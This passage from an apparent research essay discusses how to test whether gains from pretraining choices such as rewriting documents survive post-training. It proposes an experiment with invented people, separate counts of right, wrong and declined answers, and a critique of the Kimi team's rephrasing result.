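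Post-training can also shrink the apparent benefit of cleaner pretraining data. OpenAI notes that post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their corpus, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Suppose filtering these out of the corpus improves the base model's score on TruthfulQA. If post-training corrects the same errors in a model trained without the filter, the two assistants may end up almost equal, and users would hardly notice the filter's remaining benefit.

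### How to test whether a gain survives

A convincing test would take two models that differ in only one pretraining choice and give both the same post-training. Yang and colleagues did part of this with EntiGraph. Its benefit persisted after instruction tuning, but that result doesn't show how preference training and reinforcement learning would have affected it.

To test whether rewriting documents reduces false answers, a developer could train one model with rewriting and one without. Both should use the same amount of compute, including the compute spent on rewriting. The developer could invent people, assign them at random to three groups, and add pages about the first two groups to the corpus. The first group's pages would appear in several rewritten versions, and the second group's would appear equally often but only in their original wording. The third group would never appear, so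 any specific answer about them would be a guess. Results for the first group would show how much rewriting helps with the facts it restates, and results for the second would show whether it also helps with other facts.

The developer would test both models after pretraining and again after each stage of post-training. The post-training data shouldn't mention the invented people, but it can affect the two models differently. Some of its facts may be new to only one of them, and training on new facts can teach a model to guess. A gain in stored facts could therefore grow during post-training. The developer can check for this by measuring how many of the fine-tuning facts each model gets right before fine-tuning.

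The developer should test each fact with questions in several wordings and in both directions, and with a completion task in the original context. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than its base model. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, but they compared overall success rates, which can stay the same when a model gains some facts and loses others. The developer should also test the assistants with thinking on and off, and inside and outside the chat format.

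Wrong and declined answers need separate counts, as in SimpleQA. WikiProfile leaves declined answers out of its grades, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets full marks for that question. Calderon and colleagues report that ungradable answers were rare, but this may not hold for a method that teaches models to decline. These invented results show what a single accuracy score could hide:

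| Pretraining text | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 40 | 30 | −10 | −90 |
| Rewritten | 36 | 44 | 20 | −8 | −96 |

Here the gain in recall survived post-training, but the assistant also makes more false statements because it declines to answer less often. Rewriting is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. The developer should repeat both pretraining and post-training with several random seeds, since a difference of a few points could be due to chance in a single run.

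### An example: the Kimi team's rewritten text

The Kimi team's rephrasing experiment passes part of this test. Training on ten rewrites of the wiki text instead of the original raised SimpleQA accuracy by 5.1 points, and each fact appeared about equally often in both runs.

The paper reports a single accuracy score for each run. The score doesn't separate questions whose answers were in the rewritten text from those whose answers weren't, so part of the gain could come from a general improvement in answering questions. It also doesn't show whether the 5.1 extra correct answers per 100 questions replaced wrong answers or refusals. The team ran each condition only once, so the results don't show how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

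The comparison also stops before post-training. To extend it, the team could leave a random tenth of the articles unrewritten and give the models trained on original and rewritten text the same post-training. They could then count each model's right, wrong and declined answers about both sets of articles. If the model trained on rewrites still gave more right answers about the rewritten articles than the other model, and no more wrong ones, the gain would have survived post-training.
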